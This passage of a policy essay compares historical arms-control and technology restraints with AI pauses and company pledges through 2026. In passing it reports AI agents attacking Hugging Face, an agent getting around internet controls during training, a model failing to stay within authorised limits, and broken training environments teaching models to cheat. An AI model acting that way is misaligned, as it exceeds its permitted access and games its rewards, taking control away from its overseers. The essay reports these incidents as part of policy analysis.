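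The United States also made its own restraint less believable when its agents fed Moscow false reports that a secret programme had continued after 1969. Leitenberg found no trace of these reports in the available Politburo documents, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the Americans were cheating. If Washington paused AI research while its intelligence agencies spread false reports of hidden projects, Beijing might believe them.

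### A nuclear pause with no treaty behind it

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In August 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through last tests before talks opened on 31 October. The pause that followed lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it.

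On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a device two days later. By the end of October it had tested devices with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology hosted by ICAAD, an advocacy group. A Soviet delegate said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that the Soviet Union couldn't let it keep that advantage.

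Soviet preparations for new tests during the pause turned out to be a larger problem than the secret tests American officials had worried about. *Foreign Relations*, the State Department's series of historical documents, records an American estimate that Moscow had been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961 and had worked hard on new designs "ever since 1958". The pause covered only explosions, the visible last step, so laboratories could keep designing weapons. A pause limited to large AI training runs would have the same gap, because researchers could use the time to prepare to resume them.

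The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, shows that President John F. Kennedy worried about world opinion and had to persuade Britain to let him use Christmas Island in the Pacific. A democracy can therefore take months to respond fully to a breach, even one that nobody disputes. In Li Gan's model of an AI pause, even a two-month delay in restarting greatly shortens how long an agreement can last.

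The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders into trying again. They still disagreed about inspection. For years, American negotiators had asked for 20 inspections a year, then came down to between eight and ten. Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviets usually offered three, and eventually offered none. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying.

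In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors to monitor. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued. Governments negotiating over AI could easily end up with a similar agreement that limits giant data centres, which are visible to satellites, but leaves algorithms unrestricted.

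### Two nuclear powers outside the rules

France exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960, and China did so in October 1964. Neither signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. That treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

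Other countries could see what China and France were doing, but the superpowers had few good ways to stop them. Kennedy's advisers hoped that the test ban would isolate China, and they considered joint military action with Moscow if it didn't. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out Khrushchev in July 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, had correctly predicted in 1962 that Moscow probably wouldn't gain enough leverage to change China's mind. France faced milder pressure, including a case that Australia and New Zealand brought to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and it moved its tests underground after 1974.

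The restraint still held among those who had accepted it. The United States and the Soviet Union never went back to testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The weapons also spread much more slowly than Kennedy expected. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

The superpowers could tolerate France and China staying outside the treaty because the French and Chinese arsenals were tiny beside their own, and because the treaty let them keep improving their weapons through underground tests. A Chinese-American agreement on AI might survive a determined third country for the same reasons, as long as that country was years behind and the members hadn't stopped their own research completely. The precedent is much less reassuring about a holdout that is seven months behind.

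France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognised nuclear powers, and only after they had built the weapons they wanted. Ferguson describes a similar pattern in the Soviet Union, which didn't feel ready to discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up with the United States. He nevertheless thinks China should want AI arms control now, because being behind exposes it to an American attack. Beijing may agree, but in the nuclear arms race, which is Ferguson's analogy, the countries that were behind mostly responded to their weakness by building faster.

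### Japan leaves the naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Finke considers the treaty a relevant precedent for AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet designed. A cap on training compute would similarly limit future models.

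The limits ended a very expensive battleship race, but the navies competed in large cruisers instead. They built them up to the 10,000-ton limit for that class, and sometimes secretly beyond it, until a 1930 treaty restricted cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Similarly, AI developers who could no longer use more compute would probably put more effort into algorithms and data.

Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that fixed their country in third place. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused to grant it equality, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

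Japan left the naval treaty system openly, but it was secretive about what it built afterwards. In November 1937 it began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and it hid the size of those guns from the Americans for most of the Second World War. Britain, France and the United States had signed a replacement treaty in March 1936, with clauses that let them raise the limits if Japan stayed out. They raised the maximum gun size in 1937 and the maximum tonnage in 1938, and the outbreak of war in 1939 ended the remaining limits.

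This is the clearest failure of the cases here, although the limits had worked fairly well for 14 years. The three leading navies depended on battleships, and each could judge its safety only by comparing its fleet with the other two. Once one of them stopped observing its ceiling, the others had to raise theirs. The ratio also turned Japan, which was held to a smaller fleet, against the agreement. American officials who want a pause that preserves their lead over China should expect Chinese officials to resent it as Japanese admirals resented their limit of 315,000 tons.

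### The landmine ban meets a war

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel mines completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that even the main holdouts largely avoided using the weapon for years. The claim about holdouts is truer of the United States than of Russia, which laid mines in Chechnya. Russia's neighbours Finland and Poland still joined the treaty in 2012, despite Russia's absence.

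After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines on a large scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Ottawa Convention, citing the "security situation in our region", as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Poland's followed on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history.

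Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine is still a member of the landmine ban treaty, but it makes and uses mines, including 3D-printed ones. It says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't permit. In 2025, the Trump administration lifted earlier American limits on mine use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

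The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined recently in the middle of a conflict. Only five members have left, but they were the ones with the strongest reasons to want mines. They left after Russia used mines against a neighbour and they thought they might be attacked next. Russia's refusal to join can't explain the timing, because Russia had never been a member.

Most members of the landmine ban are far from Russia and can comply at little risk. The United States and China would not have that security in an AI agreement, because each is the country the other fears most. A crisis over Taiwan could lead one of them to leave a pause on AI, as the invasion of Ukraine led some of Russia's neighbors to leave the mine ban, even if neither had broken the pause.

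### One scientist and two babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. Dozens of countries had already banned such changes. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 also forbids them in the states that ratified it, but China was not a party.

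A journalist found He's clinical trial in a public registry shortly before he presented the work in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans for months but had not disclosed them. Once the work was public, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him within about a day. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

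The norm was stronger afterward. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, didn't get permission. Pressure on the norm has returned. In 2025, the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium.

He Jiankui's case shows that Beijing will punish one of its own researchers for breaking an international research norm when it has no strategic interest in the result. It is weak evidence about AGI, in which Beijing may well have such an interest. Another difference is that a court could still jail He after the babies were born, because his experiment gave him no power over it. People who fear superintelligence think that punishing its developer afterwards would be too late.

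### Why the ozone agreement held

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the usual example of restraint that worked. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first planned to halve production, soon decided to phase it out completely, and have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. Every country has joined.

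Restricting CFCs was easier because producers could sell substitutes. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only around 2% of its revenue from them and expected to make money on the substitutes. A small number of companies in a few countries made most of the rest, so negotiators knew who had to change. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out would lose export markets and, before long, its suppliers. From 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid developing countries' costs of switching, and China and India joined the protocol soon after the fund was created.

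Even this agreement had a serious violation. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions fell quickly. Scientists could detect the emissions from abroad because the gas drifts across borders, and enforcement succeeded because Beijing lost nothing important by stopping a few makers of insulating foam.

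AI shares some of these features. Few plants make the most advanced chips, so chip production is easier to control than CFC production was, and export controls on chips already resemble the protocol's trade measures. But AGI has no such substitute. A company that gave up training larger models could sell existing ones more widely or build specialised systems for medicine and science. Those products may be very profitable, but they don't replace AGI for a company whose investors funded it to build AGI, or for a government that wants a military lead.

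### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on the four factors that seem to matter most. The judgements are rough, and the AGI row describes the end of 2026.

| Restraint | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach | States able to do it | Cost of abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Very hard | Dozens | Low | Norm survived; one huge violation |
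| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | High | Easy, except underground | Three, then four | High | Collapsed; partial treaty in 1963 |
| Atmospheric test ban | Moderate, since underground tests continued | Easy | Five by 1964 | Moderate | Survived two outsiders |
| Naval limits | Very high | Easy for numbers of ships, hard for size | Five | High | Collapsed after 14 years |
| Landmines | Moderate; high on a threatened border | Easy once someone uses them | Dozens | Low in peacetime | Survived; five left |
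| Embryo editing | None | Hard before birth | Dozens | Low | Survived and strengthened |
| CFCs | Almost none | Easy within years | A few main producers | Low, with substitutes | Survived and strengthened |
| AGI research | Possibly decisive | Moderate for large sites, very hard for ideas | Two leaders | Very high | Undecided |

The outcomes correlate best with the weapon's military value. States gave up weapons for good when they thought they could manage without them, and the countries near Russia took mines back when they no longer thought so. By this measure, AGI looks like a poor candidate for restraint if its builder can control it. If its builder can't, AGI is more like a biological weapon that could infect the army that released it, and states would give up much less by holding back. The dispute about whether history favours an AI agreement is therefore partly a dispute about whether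 AGI can be controlled.

Easy detection was neither necessary nor sufficient for a restraint to hold. The bioweapons norm survived with almost no means of catching cheats, while the naval limits collapsed even though Japan announced its departure two years ahead. Detection mattered most when a breach would change what the other side did, but it was slow. It took 14 years to get strong evidence of the Soviet bioweapons programme and about six to discover the CFC-11 emissions. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the leader has a year at most. Inspectors would have to detect breaches much faster, although the bioweapons convention had no inspectors and data centres are easier to find than small-scale laboratory work.

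An AI agreement's biggest advantage is that few states lead the field. Three governments had to agree on the text of the 1963 test ban treaty, and an AI pause could start with two. But the naval treaties failed despite having few members, since any one of them was important enough to ruin the treaties. The number of states capable of advanced AI work would also grow during a long pause, as chips spread and methods improved.

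AGI differs most from the successful cases of restraint in the cost of abstaining. DuPont could drop a product that brought in about $600 million a year. Four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Most of the successful restraints required nobody to give up anything comparable.

### How far the comparison goes

People who doubt that AI can be restrained stress its commercial value, since a general-purpose model, unlike a landmine, has thousands of uses, many of them good. Nuclear energy is probably the nearest precedent for a technology with both great military and great civilian value. Ferguson, who calls his own nuclear analogy imperfect, counts about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors worldwide. Nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 15.5% in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022, partly, he argues, because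 of political overreaction to a few accidents. Societies did hold back a valuable technology, but they limited power stations more successfully than bombs, and they had coal and gas to use instead.

AI also moves faster. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI improves exponentially. Governments had time to sign a convention in 1985 that committed them mainly to research, then wait two years before agreeing on cuts. Even a partial test ban took five years to negotiate. A similar delay over AI would be several times as long as the American lead.

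Supporters of restraint reply that experts called earlier agreements impossible too. According to Global Rift, most diplomats thought nobody could write a treaty banning landmines, but negotiators finished one within 14 months of Canada's challenge. In April 1963 the American military chiefs insisted that only energetic testing "in all environments" could give the country nuclear superiority. By that September they had accepted a treaty banning tests in three environments, after the White House agreed to their conditions. A disaster would also greatly change how investors value AGI, much as the Cuban missile crisis changed what Kennedy and Khrushchev were prepared to sign.

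This reply shows that confident predictions of failure can be wrong, but not that they usually are. Cline's prediction about China, for example, was correct. The military chiefs also gave up less than it appears, since they kept the underground tests.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. A search for restraints that a major power broke or refused will find many failures and miss quiet successes, such as weapons that governments considered but never built. A list of treaties makes restraint look easier than it is, because governments mostly sign treaties about things they can bear to give up, and the list leaves out the races that nobody tried to stop. Secret violations add to this bias. If Pasechnik had not defected, historians might still count the Soviet Union among the countries that kept the bioweapons convention, and they can't know how many other governments they have wrongly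 counted as compliant.

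## Have AI companies kept their promises of restraint under competition?

Governments made the agreements on warships and nuclear tests, but private companies do most frontier AI research. These companies compete constantly, so their conduct is some of the best evidence on whether voluntary restraint lasts among rivals. By the end of 2026 they had weakened several of their written promises, but they had also begun to stop work more often.

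### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China.

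Compliance was patchy. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, none of them Chinese. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework ready for Paris and then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety results weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Outsiders can see when a company fails to publish something, but they can't easily tell whether it has kept a model's risks below a threshold that the company itself chose and measures.

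In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and study frontier risks. Many of these promises resemble those Western companies had made, but the Chinese text sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

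The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety in July 2025. It failed both Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and gave no company higher than a C+. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge. It also cautioned that Chinese companies publish less about how they govern themselves, partly because they already answer to state regulation. The low grades are therefore better evidence of how little the companies disclose than of how they behave.

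### Clauses about what rivals do

Several companies wrote exceptions for competition into their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception, which applied if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

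The reasoning is that if anyone can already get a dangerous model from one company, a second company protects few people by withholding its own. This argument holds fairly well for misuse but less well for loss of control, because each additional system could cause its own accident. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second company almost doubles the danger even if it is no more careless than the first.

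To match its rivals' safeguards, a company also needs to know what they are. OpenAI now says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. A company in that position can easily persuade itself that its rivals are doing less.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would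 lose their ability to do safety research. It also complained that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

This is the usual objection to restraint, but it came from a company known for rejecting that objection. Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had publicly stopped a training run because of it, so the pledge was never fully tested. The new policy looks like the strategy of the worried leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which can pause alone if it is far enough ahead. The policy requires much less restraint in a close race.

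### What actually stopped in 2026

The companies nevertheless held back at least six times in 2026:

| Restraint | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What rivals released during it or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from general release | The model's skill at cyberattacks | February to June | Competing models; Anthropic's lead shrank |
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
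| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Security incidents involving its own models | Several weeks in the summer | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got around internet controls during training | From late September; probably over by mid-November | Google's first Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal tests | October release dropped; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | The same models |
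| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*. The pause affected only the part of reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks well. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted in September that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious. He attributed them partly to poor filtering of broken training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat.

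Three of the six pauses followed an incident. A company whose containment has just failed has good reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals do, because the next run could cause the same damage and regulators are watching. It can also resume as soon as it has fixed the fault. These pauses show that companies will give up some time to fix a known problem, but they are weaker evidence that a company would pause when nothing had gone wrong and a competitor was catching up.

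OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which makes it a better example of a safety check working. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #188*, describes these as alignment failures and adds that OpenAI offered customers a smaller and much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said approached Astra's quality. The company still had something new to sell that autumn. An unreliable agent is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve Astra.

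No company had agreed with a rival in advance to make any of these pauses. The closest thing to a rule set beforehand was OpenAI's own framework, which requires stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it stopped internal work on the model unless that work met tighter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked. The rule changed the conditions for continuing work and delayed it by a few weeks at most. This happened just after the attack on Hugging Face, so it's hard to know what the rule would have achieved without the attack.

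Google kept releasing models after OpenAI paused. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have done much of the work on them before the pause, so the releases don't show that it gained from the pause. By late October, about a month after OpenAI stopped, Anthropic had decided to delay its own pretraining, though Amodei doesn't present this as a response to OpenAI.

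OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but the company seems to have been able to bear it. By 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic may have lost more by withholding Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead.

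### The delay without an incident

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the best evidence that a company will slow research under competition without being forced to by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company and about a fifth of the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models.

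He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. If the staff don't move back, the transfers could slow capability research for longer than the delay.

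Smaller-scale research has continued, however, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it is better at detecting misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a hold on releases doesn't limit what the company does with its models internally.

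Anthropic is limiting its internal use of new frontier models through a trial rule that makes it wait 14 days before using one to build the next, except for safety work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, so a two-week wait would leave researchers most of the time between releases. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than that interval. If each new model were capable enough to trigger the rule, researchers would usually have to work with one that was at least a generation old. This would slow research much more than anything Anthropic has imposed on itself, and Amodei wants the requirement to apply to every frontier company at once.

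Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days. But the post gives a reason to believe in the delay. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect it from theft, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. However, a Chinese laboratory or OpenAI can't tell from a prospectus whether the delay is still in force.

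### Evaluators, employees and the White House

Independent evaluators inside each company could provide some of that evidence. Anthropic promised in September to give outside experts desks, badges, company computers and access like that of its own risk teams. The experts could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not unflattering results. OpenAI soon made a similar promise. This is a case of restraint spreading through competition, a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic.

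The companies have done less than they promised. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but writes that neither company is giving them full employee-like access, largely because both have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control. Zvi also objects that a company that has to lead the race in order to improve standards speeds up everyone else too.

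Some of the pressure on the companies has come from their own staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter to the US government in July, committed no employer to anything. It asked Washington for ways to slow AI development, which suggests the signatories didn't think their employers could slow down by themselves. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae observed that Amodei's first essay on pacing, published within days, made nearly the same diagnosis but didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. The evaluators were its only unilateral step, and they let others watch the company but didn't slow it down.

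AI companies that agree with each other to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for an exemption. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and it encourages embedded evaluators, but it leaves the speed of research to the companies. Zvi reports that it also gave the laboratories the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it probably wouldn't protect a company from an antitrust suit over a joint pause.

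### The essays of 30 November

Two months later, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI argued that companies need common rules, though they disagree about who should make them. Amodei wants Congress to do it. He offers Anthropic's measures as first steps toward a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents them as experiments, which the company could end. He thinks self-regulation can't be a complete solution, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, and he prefers this to capping compute. He proposes no figures for the thresholds, which a qualified agency such as CAISI would set.

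In OpenAI's essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, rely on agreement among developers. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Their concern goes beyond the summer's accidents. They argue that even an AI that perfectly shared human values could slip out of control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, so they would raise the permitted level of intelligence only as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

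OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures even though competitors could learn from them. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could keep a model's perplexity above an agreed limit and still make the model far more capable in later training. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

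OpenAI doesn't propose where to set the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan deals better with one company refusing, because an American regulator could block that company's training run, though not one in China. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short, and would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered.

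### Who gains from slowing down?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest flotation in history. Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay. Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, told his followers that only companies with large legal teams could comply, and that those companies would write the rules themselves and then shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei wrote a lot about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would be able to switch it off.

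Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to frontier companies, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. OpenAI says it supports a competitive field of developers and doesn't want a race with a single winner.

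The design of the rules matters more than anyone's sincerity. A capability threshold stops the leader first, and smaller companies can keep catching up until they reach it, so it would set back Anthropic and OpenAI more than their followers. Compulsory audits and licences have the opposite effect, since a company with billions in revenue can afford them much more easily than a newcomer. Amodei proposes both kinds of rule. If Congress passed the audits and dropped the thresholds, the result would be much closer to what Le Pogam fears and would do little to slow anyone.

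The companies may also have reasons besides rivalry for refusing to stop. Amodei objects to a pause both because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead and because of AI's benefits. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects that he wouldn't. If Zvi is right, a verified halt in China would answer only one of Amodei's objections.

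## Which international norms on AI survive a rival's push for AGI?

Amodei and Altman both want rules that apply to their competitors, some of which are Chinese. No legislature has authority over companies in both the US and China, so without a treaty, only a norm that both governments accept could apply to all of them.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is the best-known account of how norms spread. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments to change their behaviour, as Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman behind the Red Cross, did for the care of wounded soldiers. Many norms never get past this stage. But if these people win over enough governments, support reaches a tipping point and other states join in a cascade, largely because they want the respect of those that already have. In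 the last stage, internalisation, officials and soldiers follow the norm out of habit and almost nobody argues about it any more.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but it also matters which ones join. They call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. In the campaign against landmines, a country that neither made nor used mines wasn't critical. Britain and France had made them, so their support in 1997 counted for much more.

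The United States and China are both critical to a limit on frontier AI research, and either can block the norm by ignoring it. A hundred other governments could sign without affecting any of the largest training runs. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is also less useful for technologies that might decide a war, because it relies heavily on cases such as women's suffrage, in which a government that gave way lost no power over other states. A government's wish for respect is a fairly weak motive compared with its fear of a rival with superintelligence.

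### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. Each ended with a text that binds nobody:

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | What the text did about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
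| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Promised work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Very little; mostly about access, jobs and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Very little; mostly about access, skills and growth |

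None of these texts limited development. The Seoul summit came closest, because ministers wanted to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and companies promised not to go past such points. After Seoul the subject almost disappeared. Britain had held a "safety" summit, but France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the text contained too little on national security and was vague about global governance. A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that it totally rejected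 global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned spreading the benefits of AI.

By then more than a third of the world's states had endorsed a summit text, including the two critical states. On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, that should be enough for a norm cascade. But the texts had lost content as more states signed them, and a government could comply with the New Delhi declaration without changing anything. The change of subject partly reflects the interests of the hosts, France and India, which both wanted investment and access to the technology, so it doesn't prove that governments had stopped worrying.

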